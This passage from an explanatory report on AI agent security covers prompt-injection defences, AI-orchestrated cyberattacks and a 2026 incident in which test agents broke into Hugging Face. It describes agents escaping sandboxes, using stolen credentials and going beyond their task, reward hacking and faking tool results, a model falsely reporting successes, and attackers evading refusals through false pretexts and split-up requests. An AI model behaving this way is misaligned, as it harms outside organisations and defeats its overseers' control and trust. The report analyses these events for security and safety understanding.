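Meta's rule covers such actions, but an agent can follow it and still be destructive. The PocketOS agent had access to sensitive systems and could change them, but nothing suggests that it read anything from an attacker, so it would have complied with the Rule of Two while it deleted the company's database. Meta states that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. However, Meta's diagram of the rule, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, labels every pair of properties "Safe".

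Memory creates another gap, because Meta applies the rule to one session at a time. Suppose an OpenClaw user lets the agent browse the web without access to private accounts in one session, then connects those accounts and blocks all outside content in a second. Each session has only two of the properties, but if the agent saved a malicious instruction during the first, it may follow that instruction in the second. The user would have to treat the saved notes as untrusted too.

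It is also hard to be sure that an agent cannot send data out. A tool that only reads web pages can leak a secret by including it in the address of a page it requests. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't stop data from leaving by another permitted route. Careful review of every outgoing email would not have stopped EchoLeak. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

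Despite these gaps, the rules are a better basis for protecting valuable data than filters that catch most attacks. Willison points out that catching 95% is a failing grade in web security, since an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. Meta intends its rule to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Opus 5 may be close to that standard in a browser, but 129 tests are too few to establish it. If attacks succeeded 2% of the time, there would still be about a 7% chance that none would succeed in 129 independent tests.

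Many people wanted OpenClaw because it combined all three properties. One compromise is to use two agents, one that reads strangers' messages and another that controls the owner's accounts. This helps only if the first agent can't pass malicious instructions to the second. If it can pass on only a date or an order number, for example, software can check the format, much as it does to prevent SQL injection. But a free-form summary may contain the attacker's instructions.

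## Cyberattacks run with AI agents

An attacker can also set up an AI agent instead of hijacking someone else's, by connecting hacking software to a model they have downloaded or can use through an account with an AI company. Here the attacker intends the harm, as a gunman usually does, and it is again hard to tell how much of the result comes from the tool.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

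In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it named GTG-1002.

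The group had built software in which Claude divided each operation into small jobs and gave them to other copies of Claude. MCP servers connected these copies to a web browser, a command line on other machines and security-testing programs. Most of the programs were free, open-source tools that security professionals use every day. The group had put most of its programming effort into connecting the tools to Claude.

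Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The attackers got around this by claiming that they worked for real security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Each small job also looked legitimate by itself, and the copy of Claude doing it could not see the overall plan, so anyone checking the requests one at a time would have missed the attack.

Anthropic eventually detected the group's activity because the company ran the model and could see many requests together. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

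### What people still decided

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. It searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It also kept detailed notes so that another operator could take over or resume the work later.

People chose the targets and approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. By time, the human share in these examples is about 3% to 5%, lower than the 10% to 20% Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign.

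Neither percentage measures how much the operators mattered. If they had refused to approve the use of a stolen password, the attack would have stopped there. Anthropic calls the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". That description is more accurate about how little time the operators spent than about their role in the decisions.

Claude also made the operators' job harder by reporting successes it had not had. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A person with ten minutes to review four hours of work can't check much, so the operators must have spent some of the time the agent saved them following up false leads.

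### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outside security researchers objected that they could not check Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or code samples, which investigators normally share so that others can look for the same attacker. It also did not explain why it attributed the group to China.

Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work from the timing and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. A person could not have typed each request at that rate. The speed is weaker evidence that the model's judgement mattered, because simple programs such as Knight Capital's are also fast.

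The company also has a commercial interest in how capable Claude appears, and it uses the case to argue that defenders need Claude. But it also admitted that a spy agency's contractors or staff had persuaded Claude to help them, which reflects badly on the product. The basic account is believable, but the 80% to 90% figure is one company's estimate. Later tests make it more plausible that AI agents can do this kind of work, but those tests used stronger models and cannot confirm what happened in 2025.

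### What the tools added to the campaign

Without its tools, Claude could have advised the group on how to break into a network but could not have accessed one itself. The MCP servers gave it that access and let it work on several targets at once, with separate notes for each, faster than any human team could. The data theft could not be undone.

It is less clear that the agent supplied skill its users lacked. GTG-1002 was well funded and professional, so its success, like the early chemistry demonstrations, is weak evidence of what amateurs could do. Anthropic, however, concludes that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks on this scale.

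The campaign also cannot show what the group would have achieved with the same security programs but no language model, or with Claude and only a plain command line. To find out, someone would have to run the same attack with and without either the model or the security programs.

### The same model with and without a toolkit

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines each, some modelled on real breaches. They tested language models with and without an intermediate toolkit that handles the technical details so that the model can concentrate on planning.

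With the toolkit, Claude Sonnet 4 captured at least one important machine or set of data in 37 of the 40 networks. The best system without the toolkit, which used the same model, did so in 3. Successful attacks with the toolkit took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use.

The models without the toolkit could run any command on the attacking machine, but they carried out only 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks correctly, depending on the model, and wasted effort on irrelevant ones. The toolkit therefore improved the models' reliability more than it expanded their access.

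Singer and colleagues also found that the toolkit mattered more than the size of the model. Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and cheaper model, succeeded in most of the networks when it had the toolkit. Ready-made tools alone were not enough. Caldera, an established attack-simulation program with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, made little progress on the ten networks where the researchers tried it.

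The researchers designed both the toolkit and the networks, which may have favoured the toolkit. The networks also contained only publicly known weaknesses. A network counted as a success if any attempt captured something important, so the success rate for a single attempt would have been lower than 37 out of 40. These limitations are unlikely to explain a gap of 34 networks.

### Whether models refuse to help

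GTG-1002 needed Claude to cooperate. *AgentHarm* (2024) was an early measure of whether agents cooperate with harmful requests. It has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task takes several tool calls, but the tools are harmless imitations. *AgentHarm* keeps 30% of the tasks private so that the answers don't end up in models' training data.

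An agent scores high only if it agrees to a task and completes it competently, so an agent that agrees to commit fraud but bungles it scores low. Leading models in 2024 often complied with harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Simple, reusable jailbreaks made them comply more often, and the jailbroken models could still finish the tasks.

Some developers have since added stronger protections. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's GPT-5 because a safeguard in the public version blocked the attacks. But a model that refuses every task in *AgentHarm* could still have helped GTG-1002, because the group's requests did not look malicious.

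By asking repeatedly, an attacker can also get help from a model that usually refuses. If the model refuses a request 90% of the time and each conversation is independent, an attacker who tries in 22 separate conversations has about a 90% chance of getting it to comply at least once.

An AI company can make this harder by banning customers who keep asking, but nobody can ban the users of an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it on their own computer.

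### Two tests on simulated company networks

Tests with safeguards switched off measure what a model could do for an attacker who got past them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

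AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It follows many of the recommended practices for defence, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results of the first tests, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the times and costs:

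| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to hold for much longer.

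GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might not succeed every time, even on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The larger uncertainty is whether the result carries over to real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network during the test and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A security team might have noticed an intruder that was active for 15 hours. Customers also get the model with its safeguards on.

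GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same head start, in which case the setup error cannot explain the improvement between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump in other tests, with average success on complete attack scenarios rising from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On a set of problems involring real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on those rated easy and from 17% to 39% on those rated hard. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty category. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard problems than on the easy ones, so the ratings are probably only a rough guide to difficulty.

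OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. According to OpenAI, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI also says that Astra had no part in the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents.

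### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Criminals and spies have been using much weaker models than these. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributes the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and were originally meant for security testing. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The consequences have ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

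Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's view that the agents' tools "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. However, the attacks have become faster and cheaper. The frameworks search more thoroughly than a person, adjust immediately when something fails, and cost little to run against many targets. They can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

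An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack with little direction. In a case reported by the security company CrowdStrike, an attacker told an agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina but did not explain how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a problem website developers have known how to prevent for many years. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, told a conference that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that many of these groups use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, they can start a new session and try again.

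The NCSC did not publish figures, so the size of the rise is unknown. Victims and investigators may also have become better at recognising AI in attacks that would have happened anyway. The rise seems recent. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November, British officials were still saying that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws.

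Fast, exhaustive searching also makes these attacks easy to detect. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be designed for stealth. It says that, for now, ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

### Better tools or better models

The attackers' programs for scanning networks and guessing passwords existed long before language models could use them. One could conclude that the models were the missing part. But the Carnegie Mellon comparison found that a model could fail almost everywhere and then succeed almost everywhere once it had a suitable toolkit. The tests differ in what they changed:

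| Test | What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | Claude Sonnet 4 | Toolkit added | From 3 to 37 of 40 networks |
| The Last Ones | The network | Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | From 16 to 22 of 32 steps on average |
| Zero Energy | The network | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | From no successes to 11 in 11 completed runs |

Either change can make a large difference, and the effect of each depends on the other. With the toolkit, Sonnet 4 broke into 34 more networks. A model that could already break into all 40 without it would not improve on this measure, though it might still work faster or more cheaply.

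Strong models also blur the distinction because they can build tools that a weaker model would have to be given. Constantin notes that the Astra models built or repaired their own tools in the Zero Energy tests, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. A defender who withholds a particular program from such a model may only delay it.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that models increasingly gain hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, developers cannot prevent a model from gaining this ability simply by leaving cyberattacks out of its training.

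The explanation probably differs from attack to attack. The autumn attackers mostly exploited old weaknesses with older or cheaper models, and the frameworks helped a lot to make those models useful. Better models made the difference on Zero Energy, which had no planted weakness and which the previous model never solved. This may be why the NCSC reported no new capability in November and a week later published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

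Attackers may soon have better models. In 2025 open-weight models trailed the leading ones on cybersecurity tasks by 6 to 10 months, and AISI later found that the gap had narrowed. AISI cautions that those tests came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made a jump in capability, which open models may or may not repeat. If an open model matched GPT-6.2 Astra at a similar price, attacking 30 networks, the number GTG-1002 targeted, would cost about $5,000 in model use. The attackers would no longer need to deceive an AI company, and no company could cut off their access.

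NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. Reducing the effort an attack takes could still draw in people who previously thought it too much trouble, and make small organisations worth attacking.

### Defenders with the same tools

Much of this software was made for defence. Companies hire security testers to break into their networks and report how they did it, but such tests are expensive and need rare skills. Singer and colleagues published their toolkit because they think earlier tools of this kind helped defenders more than attackers, and they expect automated testing to do the same. SpecterOps (2026), which helped build Zero Energy, now uses OpenAI's cybersecurity models in authorised tests for its customers. The British government is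 trying out leading models in its cyber defence, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from its investigation of GTG-1002.

AI is also helping to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core software in one month. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and many of the autumn's victims had not fixed known weaknesses.

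Attackers may still have the advantage for some time. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target's computers or makes 20 failed attempts. A hospital that gives an agent permission to change its live systems risks the kind of accident that deleted PocketOS's database. It can safely let the agent look for weaknesses in a copy of its network, but a person will often have to check and install the fixes while the attacker's agent keeps searching.

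## The Hugging Face breach: agents that obtained tools they were not given

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. They then used other people's credentials and worked together through message boards that OpenAI had not provided.

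### The test and its missing safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to attack a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed agents to exploit only one specified weakness and warned that any other route would fail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

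OpenAI's sandboxes typically gave an agent a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages, although the settings varied between tests. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the packages came through an internal OpenAI service so that agents would not need to contact the internet.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

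To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The models also refused such requests less often than usual, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. The tests lacked the system prompts (standing instructions) that OpenAI's commercial products use, and the second model that reviews risky tool calls. OpenAI also did not run its software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour on these tests.

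### From the first notes to the August reports

OpenAI's technical report and its summary for general readers, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the notes and the forbidden access |
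| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of the package service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the package service. OpenAI finds the intrusion and rebuilds the service, which erases the notes |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start new message boards |
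| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its own research systems |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face, then the public |
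| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Rebuilding the package service removed the notes, but the research model kept what it had learned. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could reach the internet and leave each other messages, and it started doing both again within about a day of the tests resuming.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own role three days later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

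### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, the machines that serve its users, and gained root access (complete control) on at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

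Agents also downloaded a user's private 731-megabyte file from Hugging Face and copied parts of other private datasets into public ones. During the breach, they used four accounts on four other online services, two of them only to read data.

The 956 secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) came from OpenAI. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read the secrets from a storage service. This intrusion was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI traces at least part of the intrusion to agents running on another unreleased model from the same family as Astra. Those agents used keys that earlier agents had left behind.

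Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it found the software it distributes clean, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When it published the disclosure, the company was still checking whether the intruders had reached any customers' data. An agent changed one private code repository, but the change never reached a released product. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on the operation of its products.

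### About 700 attackers

Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never joined the board.

Of 533 agents that found the board and were active during the attack, more than 90% took part. A few refused. One wrote in its reasoning that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical", and another posted on the board that it declined to help.

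These counts come from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators could not read that much in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it for them. The model made mistakes, and the investigators worry that it described the agents too charitably or exaggerated how well they coordinated. About 7% of the transcripts also contain tool results that agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments, and they are unlikely to have changed the count of agents in the attack by much. The investigators' account of why the agents acted is less certain than that count.

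### Why a list of tools understated the danger

Before the tests, someone at OpenAI could have written an accurate list of what each agent had. The list would have left out most of what the agents used:

| | What OpenAI provided | What agents obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Software packages through an internal service | General internet access |
| Credentials | A shared login for that service, until early July | Administrator credentials for the service, 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and Hugging Face's own |
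| Communication | None between agents on separate tasks | Message boards and shared file storage |
| Computers | A sandbox | A machine that another company's customer was renting, and Hugging Face's servers |

Spera's idea of closure, which is everything a system can eventually reach from what it starts with, describes this case better than a list of tools does. An agent that can install packages may be able to reach the internet, where it may find a password that opens a company's servers. Each step depends on skill, so a model too weak to find the flaws would have stayed in its sandbox, and the list of tools would have covered nearly everything it could do. The same tools can therefore give a stronger model a larger action space, so a set of tools that was safe for last year's model needs to be checked again for this year's.

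The list of granted tools still matters, because an agent has to start with the tools it is given. The agents got out through the package service, which OpenAI has since removed from this research environment. Someone deciding whether to grant a tool has to consider what else the agent could get with it and which other agents it could contact.

Communication mattered because one agent's discovery became everyone's. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a working password. If they can't communicate, an average of about one agent will have a password. If they share what they find, the chance that they all have one is:

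1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

The average number of agents with a password rises from about 1 to about 840, although no agent becomes more skilled. The real events followed this pattern. The agent that found the 14 credentials posted them at once. The next day it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information. Another agent confirmed the method on the board, and hundreds of agents stopped other work to join in.

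Some agents also ruined their own chances at the test to run experiments for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that one agent of similar ability could not have, even with much more time, but they concede that this is hard to prove without further experiments. The group was often disorganised, with agents blocking each other's work and ignoring requests to pause.

### Whether the agents were only trying to pass a test

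OpenAI's explanation is that the models had learned to find and use unintended tools when the intended ones were missing or inadequate. In one training task, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular timestamp, but the site had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator privileges, and used them to change the time. It got full credit, which encouraged the same behaviour in later tasks. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

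This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators think some of the tasks cannot be solved with the specified weakness. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is strong evidence that agents looked for other tools when the ones they had could not solve a task.

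According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool a grader. They had worked out how to produce the test's flags within hours of starting the main message board. They did not simply submit them, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. OpenAI's first account of the motive, in July, was less accurate and said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions.

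It is reassuring that nobody has found evidence that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. But even with a harmless-sounding aim like passing a test, an agent can keep seeking tools if the task is impossible, because no set of tools will be enough. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working towards their own scores and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group.

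The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. One stopped because it had no authority to harm a real company, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated this message as permission, although the other agent had no authority either. Early reports had suggested that the agents did not realise they were doing anything wrong. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously, but he was judging from what it did on Hugging Face's systems, before investigators examined the written reasoning.

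### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. Qu and colleagues' study of coding agents also found that the software around a model can greatly change how often it oversteps.

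OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not give the actual rates. It attributes the drop to ChatGPT's set-up in one part of its technical report and to the set-up of Codex, its coding product, in another. OpenAI also writes that the rate "can" fall this far, which suggests that it did not always do so.

If the finding is right, ordinary customers face a much smaller risk than the incident suggests. But the models only become less likely to attack, which reduces expected harm without changing the worst case. Suppose 5% of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would attack an outside system. A hundredfold reduction would leave ten. Those ten could still find a password and share it, though the other agents would be less likely to use it. The reduction also protects only people who run the model in that set-up, which OpenAI's own testers did not use.

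OpenAI also thinks its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the same behaviour should be fairly easy for it to catch. An alert also helps only if staff act on it. The alert on 27 June led staff to a test in which agents were using the package service as a message board, but staff let the test continue.

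### Criticism and OpenAI's replies

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely accepts this and admits that some early signs should have led to a faster response. It says a different team had seen the message board in May, and the people who handled the July outage did not understand its significance.

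The outside investigation had its own limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove confidential material from the final text. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched questions METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators did not examine the later break-in at OpenAI, the company's response or how the behaviour arose in training. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free model use. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from cases they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Some of their findings were unflattering to OpenAI, including that the agents knew they were out of bounds. Still, the investigation needed OpenAI's agreement, and a company in that position can keep outsiders from investigating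 the most awkward questions.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, with access to the models and their training data. It has documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

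Hugging Face complained about the safeguards on commercial AI models, which blocked its staff from analysing the attack because the records were full of real attack commands. The attacking agents had run without these safeguards. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, for the analysis instead. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams more freedom to use its models.

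OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It shut down the research model, paused some training of models it planned to release, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also starting to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping. This addresses the cause more directly than a stronger sandbox does, though a model that stops too readily will give up on hard problems it could have solved.

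### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open from the start, so the models did not have to escape to reach the internet.

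One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, also tried to obtain tools it had not been given. To publish a malicious software package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had considered that this might be the real internet, but convinced itself that it wasn't. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued its attacks after recognising that the target was real, whereas a newer research model stopped.

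Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better, because a wrong instruction about internet access cannot explain why Opus 4.7 carried on. Anthropic mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

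Meta announced in early August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Meta blamed Irregular for accidentally giving the model internet access, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. A source quoted by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had changed the hacked company's internal systems.

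In October, CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, said that AI models under test had broken into live systems in India and read confidential records. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) reports that the agency named no firms. Some of these cases may therefore overlap with those that AI companies had already disclosed. None of the Indian organisations had noticed the intrusions until the AI companies told them, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed either.

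## How researchers and European law treat tools as a source of risk

Long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, researchers disagreed about whether developers should let AI systems act at all. Later writers looked for ways to describe how much a system can affect. The European Union's AI Act now lets regulators consider a model's tools when they judge its risk.

### Tool AI and agent AI

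In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to make superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals. He thought even a careful attempt would have more than a 90% chance of ending badly. He wanted developers to consider "tool AI" instead, which only gives advice. In this debate, "tool" means the AI itself, not something an AI uses, such as a browser or a bank login.

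Both kinds of AI first use their data to work out which action would best achieve some aim. A tool AI then explains the result to its user, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can ignore it. He argued that such a program may misunderstand a question but has no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

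As Karnofsky described it, a tool AI could take a few simple, safe actions to collect data, and could be given more freedom once experience had shown that a particular human check was unnecessary. WebGPT, with its short list of browser commands, came close to this description. But it can be hard to tell which actions are safe. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service for installing software packages, which must have looked harmless to the people who provided it.

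In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen replied that agents would outcompete tool AI because they are both more profitable and more intelligent. The argument about profit starts from the time people take. As software gets faster, a person who approves its actions accounts for more and more of the delay. Suppose an employee spends 60 seconds checking each refund that an assistant proposes:

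| Assistant's time per refund | Total with the check | Total without it | Gain in speed from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 60 seconds | 2 times |
| 10 seconds | 70 seconds | 10 seconds | 7 times |
| 1 second | 61 seconds | 1 second | 61 times |

The firm may still want the check. If the employee's minute costs 50 cents and each mistake would cost the firm $1,000, a check that catches every mistake pays for itself as long as the assistant gets more than 1 refund in 2,000 wrong. Below that error rate, the firm saves money by dropping the check, even though the assistant could still empty the account. The firm also has little reason to count other people's losses.

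Branwen argues that acting also makes an AI more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and what to try next. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first reached professional standard by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

The essay also includes a short proof. An agent can always hold back from acting and just give advice, so the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool AI. The reasoning is the same as for worst-case harm. If A′ is again the larger action space and B is the best result available, then:

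B(A′) ≥ B(A)

Adding actions therefore can't lower the best possible result or the worst possible harm. Branwen assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The coding agents that deleted live databases had not reliably learned this.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, disagreed about the economics. In Branwen's summary, he expected narrow tool AI to win out despite agents' advantages. So far, developers have mostly done what Branwen predicted. Action tools grew to a majority of downloads in Stein's count. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the laboratories' interest in agents to user demand.

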